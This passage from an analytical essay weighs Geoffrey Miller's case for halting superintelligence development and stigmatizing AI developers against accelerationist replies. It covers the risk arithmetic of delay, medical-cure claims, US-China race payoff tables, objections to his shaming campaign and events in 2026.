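Both assumptions favor haste. If ASI prevented only a tenth of deaths at first, lowering the risk by 0.07 points would be enough to justify the delay, and counting future generations would make the required reduction much smaller still. If a delay cut Miller's p(doom) from 50% to the 5% he thinks possible, the same arithmetic would justify waiting decades. Verdon puts the risk at about zero, so for him even a week's delay wastes lives.

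But the calculation also means Miller has to show that people would use a delay well, since delay reduces the risk only if they do. If nobody learned anything about alignment during a year's pause, and AI development then resumed as before, up to 55 million people would have died without any reduction in the risk.

The calculation also leaves out consent. A dying patient might reasonably accept a 10% chance of disaster in exchange for a cure, but with ASI, that patient's healthy neighbors would have to take the same risk.

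### Miller on curing death

In March 2026 Miller argued against the claim that ASI would need only a few years to cure cancer and defeat death. He posted his argument on X and put a slightly revised version on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day, under the title *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*.

His first reason is that the data don't exist. Companies used billions of real examples from the internet to train AI to produce art, music and language. Nobody has a comparable record of what happens, molecule by molecule, in the bodies of people of different ages, ancestries and illnesses, and privacy laws make one hard to collect. He argued that an ASI couldn't make up for the missing data by reading biology papers, just as the image and music models didn't learn only from papers about art and music.

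His second reason is that feedback from bodies is slow. Developers improve chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model toward answers that people rate highly. Someone can judge a song in minutes, but finding out whether a drug slows aging, and what else it does, takes years or decades because researchers have to wait for people to age, however clever the drug's inventor is.

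Many people who read Miller's post take ASI seriously, and several objected. One suggested that an ASI could run trillions of experiments on tiny chips that carry living tissue, and test treatments on worms that live only weeks or on zebrafish bred to develop cancer in two to four weeks. With enough computing power, the same reader added, it might simulate a body from the atoms up. Miller replied that biology has no first principles comparable to the laws physicists use to model the weather, and that its processes range from femtoseconds to decades. He expected "nano bots" sent to remove cancer cells to kill the first several thousand patients in "surprising and gruesome ways".

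Miller's argument about the chips was weaker. He said that nobody had the data needed to run those experiments, and the commenter asked why an ASI would need data to run experiments meant to produce it. Miller didn't really answer, saying only that the whole scenario would sound "wildly speculative" to biomedical researchers. He could have pointed out that tissue on a chip doesn't grow old the way a person does. The commenter wasn't an accelerationist. He thought humanity should pause at AGI and was confident that ASI would not cure death "quickly and easily", but he found it plausible that an aligned ASI could soon develop a cure for aging.

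Another commenter said that most people define ASI as something that either has such abilities or will soon give them to itself. That definition makes the claim about cures true but uninformative, because it leaves open whether anyone can build such a thing. The commenter expected tedious real-world experiments to take a decade at most. Miller answered that an ASI can't solve a problem it can't model, and guessed, without explaining the figure, that researchers have only 0.01% of the data they need. He said that collecting the rest would require the consent of millions of people, and that letting an ASI gather it without restrictions would lead to a "body horror dystopia". The commenter replied that China would be happy to allow it.

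A third reader agreed with Miller and thought people were confusing different kinds of difficulty. Winning a mathematics olympiad and curing death are both hard, but curing death is so much harder that winning an olympiad is little evidence of being able to do it.

Miller is probably right that cures would take longer than enthusiasts expect, but delay would still postpone them. If an ASI needed twenty years to cure aging, starting a year later would push the cure back a year. Miller's argument therefore also requires that researchers could do most of the slow work without ASI, and he claims they could. He argues that redirecting the hundreds of billions of dollars now spent on ASI each year to longevity research would raise that field's funding at least 100-fold and probably solve the problem sooner. But a ban wouldn't redirect the money this way, because investors put it into AI for the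 expected return, and many would move it to something other than longevity.

His argument also fits a little awkwardly with his fear of ASI. If missing data and slow experiments hold an ASI back in medicine, they might also hold it back in making weapons. The two views are compatible, because killing people takes much less knowledge than keeping them healthy for centuries. But Miller has to consider the limits of intelligence when he assesses the dangers of ASI, as well as when he disputes the benefits accelerationists promise.

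Verdon's evidence in 2026 was mixed. He told Hsu that everybody knows someone with a complex health problem that an AI solved after spending more time on it than a doctor could. Such stories suggest that chatbots help with diagnosis, but not that they can find new cures. He also cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as doing something no human mind could do. AlphaFold is the kind of narrow system Miller accepts. It learned from a public archive that laboratories had spent about half a century filling, which supports Miller's point about data. Verdon himself said that AI doesn't yet have enough "parameters and intelligence, frankly, to fully grok biology".

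Verdon is also a poor representative of the view Miller was attacking. He favors longer lives but is wary of immortality, because he thinks evolution would have made people immortal if that were best. He said he doesn't need to live forever.

### If America stops, will China build it?

Even someone who accepts all of Miller's worries might think that stopping is useless if China carries on. Miller told the 2025 conference that this misunderstands the strategic situation. He thinks America and China are "racing off a cliff" and will stop once both see the danger.

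Two tables show what has to be true for him to be right. In each cell, the first number is how good the outcome is for America and the second is how good for China. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now.

If ASI rewards whoever builds it:

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

America does better by racing whether China stops (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1), and the same holds for China. So both race, and both end up worse off than if both had stopped.

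If any ASI ruins everyone:

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **America races** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Now racing never helps. If China stops, America should stop as well. If China races, it makes no difference what America does.

Most of the argument about China is therefore about which table is correct. When Greer asked about a pause, Verdon said that even if the two countries made a deal, "secretly they wouldn't pause", because there is "too much upside", which follows from the first table. Miller said that nobody would be tempted to cheat once the major players realized that building ASI was suicide, which follows from the second table.

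Real governments would be unsure which table described their situation. Suppose both think ASI might ruin everyone but would otherwise bring the payoffs in the first table. If we take the invented numbers literally, a government that puts the risk at 10% values racing alone at 3.6 (90% of 4), which beats the 3 it gets if both stop, so it cheats. At Miller's 50%, racing alone is worth only 2, so it keeps the deal. The dividing line is 25%, and a ban holds only if both governments put the risk higher than that. A government that takes the danger seriously but puts it at 20% will still cheat.

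Coordination also depends on trust. In the same example, a government that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, at any risk short of certainty, because the rival's racing already exposes it to the danger. So Miller was too optimistic when he said that the two players could "easily coordinate". Each would have to believe that the other was frightened, and would probably want inspections to confirm that the other had stopped.

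Miller has followed this question since at least October 2023, when he shared a report on AI safety in China with the forum. At the conference he said only that "maybe" Xi Jinping could be persuaded, on the grounds that the Communist Party would lose all its power to an "ASI-emperor". This argument is shrewd because it appeals to a ruler's interest in staying in charge and doesn't require him to care about humanity. But Miller gave no evidence that Xi believes it.

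The plan to race also has a gap. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, asks what happens if America reaches AGI a year or two before China. China catches up if America does nothing with its lead. If America is to use the lead to stop China, advocates of racing should explain how.

The China argument is also weaker against ordinary safety rules than against a ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* concludes that such rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would hurt or help America. That is a good reply to accelerationists who oppose all regulation, but Miller can't use it, because he wants America to stop altogether.

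Verdon told Hsu that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI power, because a country or company far ahead of the others could dominate them. On that view, it would be bad for America to stop while China continued, but also bad for America to win by a wide margin.

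## Miller's call to stigmatize AI developers and the answers to it

Miller wants AI development to be stigmatized before it is outlawed. He thinks a ban on ASI would depend on police, inspectors and informants, who would enforce it only if they already saw building ASI as wrong. In 2025 he told a critic on LessWrong that he saw "no prospect" of strong enforcement without moral stigma because, he argued, police won't use force against developers to enforce rules they don't find righteous.

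### The 2023 forecast

Miller developed the idea in his May 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, which had asked how likely AGI was by January 2043. He thought most forecasters focused on how hard AGI is to build and assumed that money and talent would keep coming. He expected a public backlash to cut off both.

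Miller expected the anger to start with narrow AI. Lawyers, accountants and journalists would lose their jobs, probably within 5 to 20 years, and would have the education and free time to organize. Erotic chatbots with the voice of a neighbor or an ex-lover would disgust both Christian conservatives and feminists. Terrorists and stalkers would kill people with drones or hacked cars. He thought people already feared AI because of films like *The Terminator*, so each scandal would only need to direct that fear at a real company.

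Miller named four places where the anger would slow research:

- **Talent.** Developers would become "undateable as mates", their parents would disown them and landlords would turn them away. He thought they would be easy to shame, because they are used to admiration and could earn good money in gaming or cybersecurity.
- **Funding.** Moral disgust spreads by contact, so a hated AI lab would taint the corporation that owned it. Investors would sell, and the falling share price would push the owner to close the lab or get rid of it.
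- **Suppliers.** Blame would travel backward from the lab to its chipmakers, cloud providers, banks, lawyers and janitors. Miller called this "ethical back-propagation", after the method that trains neural networks by passing errors back through their layers.
- **Law.** Governments find it easier to ban what people already find repugnant. His examples were chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s.

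In the essay, Miller also partly answers the objection that a ban requires a surveillance state. He wrote that stigma "automatically imposes the panopticon", since people would watch their friends and colleagues and report AGI developers as they would report human traffickers. This might take fewer inspectors than the world government Verdon fears, but Verdon would probably find it no more attractive.

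Miller said in the essay that he was only forecasting a backlash and took no position on whether it would be good. But in the comments he told one reader that the methods activists had used against research on intelligence and sex differences could do more social good if people used them against AI.

### From forecast to campaign

By 2025 Miller was openly urging people to stigmatize AI developers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had called on people who fear AI to speak about the danger with more courage. Miller replied on LessWrong that they should also have the courage to call the people responsible evil. He meant the industry's leaders, employees (including safety researchers), funders and lobbyists, as well as anyone "defending it on social media", which covers accelerationists who have never worked for an AI company.

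Miller wanted developers to first go through the worst ostracism of their lives and "a few months of the worst existential despair they've ever felt". Campaigners would then offer them redemption if they blew the whistle on their former employers and joined the fight against ASI.

His main argument was that parents who say someone is threatening their children don't sound credible if they stay on friendly terms with that person. The argument has some merit, and it probably explains why many people find warnings from AI companies so strange. But denouncing strangers online requires little sacrifice, so it is much weaker evidence of sincerity than giving up a job or a fortune.

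Miller took the campaign to the National Conservatism conference that September. He wanted people everywhere to shun ASI developers, whom he called "betrayers of our species" and "apostates to our faith". He spent only a few minutes on extinction, because he had found that many listeners were "weirdly unconcerned" by it. Most of the talk was about permanent unemployment, AI girlfriends and students who cheat with chatbots. In his 2023 essay, jobs and sex were the first two triggers of the anger he predicted, and he was now trying to provoke that anger.

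Miller confronted Sankar later the same day. Nguyen reported in The Verge, in *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, that Miller told him people in the AI industry "explicitly want mass unemployment". Sankar answered calmly. Using Miller's phrase from that morning's session, he agreed that secular Silicon Valley had filled a "God-shaped hole" with its belief in AGI. But he said that "the AI genie is out of the bottle" and that this needn't lead to a transhumanist future, because Americans could use AI as a tool to build things. Sankar was an odd target, because Palantir mostly applies AI to defense and business problems, and he was defending something close to the narrow AI that Miller accepts.

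The audience was on Miller's side, though not necessarily for his reasons. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who also spoke at the conference, attributed the hostility to a belief that technology companies had colluded to silence conservatives. He told Nguyen that no fruitful discussion was possible with people whose real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists". A LessWrong user similarly argued that much of this anger was about "woke" AI and that a company could appease the critics with a chatbot that promoted right-wing politics. Miller asked how many Trump supporters the user had actually talked to about AI safety. His question was fair, but it didn't settle what would happen to the alliance if a company released such a chatbot.

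### Violence and narrow AI

Miller has ruled out violence from the start. In 2023 he wrote that he didn't mean a "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, and that violent activists throw away their moral advantage. He has also posted on X that as a libertarian he believes in never initiating force. He does want the state to use force against developers who break a ban.

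Miller told a commenter in 2023 that it would be hard to produce "just the right amount" of stigma, enough to pause AI for decades without anyone getting physically hurt. The commenter, who also wanted a peaceful movement, doubted that anyone could calibrate the stigma. In the essay, Miller imagined police and bodyguards finding AI researchers "too disgusting to protect", which would expose the researchers to the attacks he opposes. He didn't explain how a campaign would stop short of that.

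His exemption for narrow AI has a similar problem. Keeper, the matchmaking company he advises, has no plans to build ASI, as he told the conference. But most of the scandals in his 2023 forecast involve narrow AI. In his theory, disgust also spreads to whatever is nearby, so people furious about AI girlfriends may not exempt AI matchmakers.

### What accelerationists say about the campaigners

The harshest accelerationist attacks on record were aimed at Aella, a widely read writer in Rationalist circles, rather than at Miller. She had announced on X a free month-long residency called PLZDONTKILLUS for people who want to make videos about the dangers of AI. Andreessen's "lifestyle grift" post was a comment on this announcement. As Clarke quotes it, he wrote that "unaccountable dark money" supported an "inner party" of doomers, while the "outer party" was "young people who believe the propaganda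 and ruin their lives". Verdon commented that doomers were building "psyop factories". He added, "This is evil and will cause mass anxiety", and said the anxiety would be more dangerous than the AI products.

In the surviving posts, neither man replies to Miller's call for ostracism. Their comments are still relevant because they objected to a milder campaign than the one he wants.

Andreessen's post contains no evidence about the money. Verdon's charge is more interesting because a campaign could make people miserable even if its warnings were true. On Manifold he said he often hears from former doomers who were depressed until they found e/acc, including some who later started companies. Those are the people who would write to him, so we can't tell from their messages how common such despair is. His comparison with AI products also depends on his belief that the risk of extinction is about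 zero. Someone who put it at 10% would think a good deal of anxiety was worth it.

Verdon was also using Miller's method when he called the residency evil. Miller thinks shame evolved to protect groups from people who harm them. Verdon has a similar theory, though he disagrees with Miller about who is doing the harm. He told Hsu that society has an immune system, in which "we shame people" who act against the common good, and that self-interested people hijack it the way parasites hijack the body's defenses. He agreed that most doomers mean well but suspected "their bosses or their boss's boss" of using them to centralize power.

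Verdon has some experience of being shunned. Greer told him that someone at the Berkeley conference where they were filming was appalled at the idea of giving him a platform. Verdon said that people make him "radioactive" but often change their minds when they meet him and find a "warm Canadian". He also said founders in San Francisco lean toward e/acc while Berkeley leans toward doom. If so, ostracism in Berkeley can't have hurt him much, because the founders and investors he needed were in San Francisco. Miller's plan faces the same problem wherever developers live among people who admire them.

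### Objections from people who share Miller's fears

Some of the best objections came from people who think AI is dangerous. An alignment researcher at OpenAI joined the 2025 thread, pointed out that he was one of the people Miller wanted to shame, and doubted that shaming would work. He said he was open to talking with people who disagreed with him, but not with people who compared AI developers to Nazis, and that much of his extended family had died in the Holocaust. A participant other than Miller had brought up Adolf Eichmann to argue that an evil man can still be a good husband. The researcher also compared Miller's approach to that of the animal rights group PETA and thought that radicals often delay the causes they support.

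Another critic had already warned Miller that calling people evil closes off communication and gradual change. Miller replied, "Yes, I am," and said that developers and safety experts had talked for a decade, that well-meaning people had joined the companies to nudge them toward caution, and that none of it had worked. The companies did keep building more powerful systems throughout that time, which gives his claim some support. But the failure of persuasion doesn't show that insults would work better, and the OpenAI researcher's reaction is weak evidence that they wouldn't.

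That other critic thought campaigners should tell a developer that "the work you're doing is evil" but usually shouldn't tell him that he is evil. He cited a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Meir prays for some local hooligans to die, and his wife Berurya corrects him because the verse he relies on asks for an end to sins rather than sinners. The distinction is useful in practice because someone can quit a job more easily than he can accept that he is a monster. Miller replied that the companies pay people so much to ignore their consciences that the evil becomes "very individual". Even if he is right, this only shows that individuals are to blame for their work, not that they would behave badly anywhere else.

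A third participant agreed that working at an AI company should carry a stigma, and had taken his mother to protests outside AI companies' offices. He worried about misjudging someone's character, since an apology doesn't undo ostracism. Miller accused him of believing that only lower-class criminals can be evil, which he hadn't said. The participant asked Miller for something more useful, a guide to maintaining a moral stance with friends who build these systems without immediately losing every friendship. Miller's plan needs such a guide, because friends' disapproval would hurt developers most.

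A fourth critic thought Miller was attacking too early. He argued that calling someone evil forces onlookers to decide whether the accuser or the accused is the bad guy, and that they will often decide against a small movement. Shaming meat-eaters seems to work in parts of India where most people are already vegetarian, but he expected it to backfire elsewhere. He also noted that people judge whether AI risk is serious partly by listening to AI scientists and executives, so campaigners may depend on the people Miller wants to denounce. He suggested targeting only the chief executives.

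Miller answered that most people already agree with him but don't know they are in the majority. He wanted campaigners to publicize the size of that majority so that its members would feel safe condemning the minority. The critic had seen a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 12% disagreed. But Miller needs a majority that disapproves of people working at companies like OpenAI, and someone can want the government to prioritize the risk while still being proud of a daughter who works there.

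### Where shame has slowed an industry

Miller credits stigma with helping to end slavery and to limit chemical weapons, landmines and the spread of nuclear weapons. The effect of stigma in these cases is hard to separate from other causes, such as wars and new laws. The ban on chemical weapons also took longer than Miller implied by calling it "fairly easy". The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use in war, but governments didn't agree to stop making them until 1993.

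Pornography is a harder case for Miller because it thrives despite its stigma, as a reader pointed out in the comments on the 2023 essay. The reader thought a stigma would have to be as strong as the one against incest to stop AI. Miller, who has taught courses on human sexuality for two decades, replied that a few people can make a pornographic film with a few thousand dollars of equipment, whereas AI requires expensive computers and skilled staff. Opponents of AI therefore have more places to apply pressure. His argument has become stronger since, because the most capable systems now depend on enormous data centers.

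The same reader argued that if shame drives out people with a conscience, those "OK working in the dark" will decide what gets built. Miller's essay supports this, since he wrote that fields under attack end up full of ornery people who have learned to cope with being attacked. Miller's answer to the reader was mainly about the structure of the pornography business and didn't address this argument.

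Miller's best example comes from his own profession, where he said activists had slowed behavior genetics, evolutionary psychology and research on intelligence by scaring off students, cutting government funding and keeping papers out of leading journals. Those fields relied on universities and grant committees, where a fairly small number of disapproving people could do a lot of damage. AI companies have paying customers, which makes them more like pornography, gambling and drugs, businesses that came up in the thread because they had flourished despite disapproval.

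Like the customers of vice industries, AI's customers are likely to keep buying despite stigma, but AI also needs facilities that are hard to hide. This suggests that stigma would do more by persuading officials to refuse permits than by making it harder for developers to find partners.

### The forecast against events in 2026

Events in 2026 can show whether the four effects have begun, but they can't refute Miller's forecast, because it runs to 2043 and depends on a backlash that may not have properly started.

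Investors have kept funding AI developers despite Miller's call to stigmatize them. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares that month, the largest initial public offering on record. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day. Suppliers also seem to have been willing to work with Anthropic, since a sale of that size requires many bankers, lawyers and accountants.

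The evidence on talent is mixed. Coxon resigned from Anthropic ten weeks before the offering and, Duncan reports, gave up equity that would have vested in two months. His post got more than a hundred million views within a day, and over two dozen members of Congress said something had to be done. Miller asks repentant developers to leave and tell the public what insiders believe, and Coxon did roughly that. But he said he left because of the danger, and nothing in the accounts of his departure suggests that friends had shunned him first. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company even though he publicly agreed with Coxon and put the odds of AI killing everyone within a decade above one in ten.

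In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. They didn't promise to quit. The letter shows that many people in the industry are worried, but not that they are ashamed. Miller might say that the companies have to pay enormous salaries to overcome shame, but competition for scarce skills would produce them too.

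Speaking out also brought condemnation. Musk called the Coxon affair a psy-op. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build superintelligence, yet he had written an essay attacking Anthropic employees for casually announcing that their work could kill billions. If developers expect this reaction, some will keep quiet, but Miller's path to redemption requires them to speak out.

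Open shaming of the industry has become more common. Common Dreams reported that the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, had launched a database of the biggest "AI villains". The article's complaints are about lost jobs, displaced human thought and damage to the environment. The campaign resembles the one Miller forecast in 2023, but nothing connects it to him. Its supporters might also accept changes that did nothing to prevent extinction.

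Andreessen thinks the public hostility is mostly an illusion. In a May 2026 podcast, according to the summary *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI* (2026), he blamed negative polls on loaded questions and a hostile press, and said people's heavy use of AI was better evidence of what they think. He also cited a poll that ranked AI 29th among Americans' concerns. The ranking is a problem for Miller, because people seldom ostracize others over an issue they rank so low. Heavy use is weaker evidence of approval, because many people use social media every day and despise the companies that run it.

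State laws have moved furthest in Miller's direction, but they regulate AI companies as legitimate businesses, whereas he wants governments to treat ASI development as a crime. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California's law, in force since January 2026, also protects whistleblowers, which makes that part of Miller's path to redemption safer even for employees nobody has shamed.
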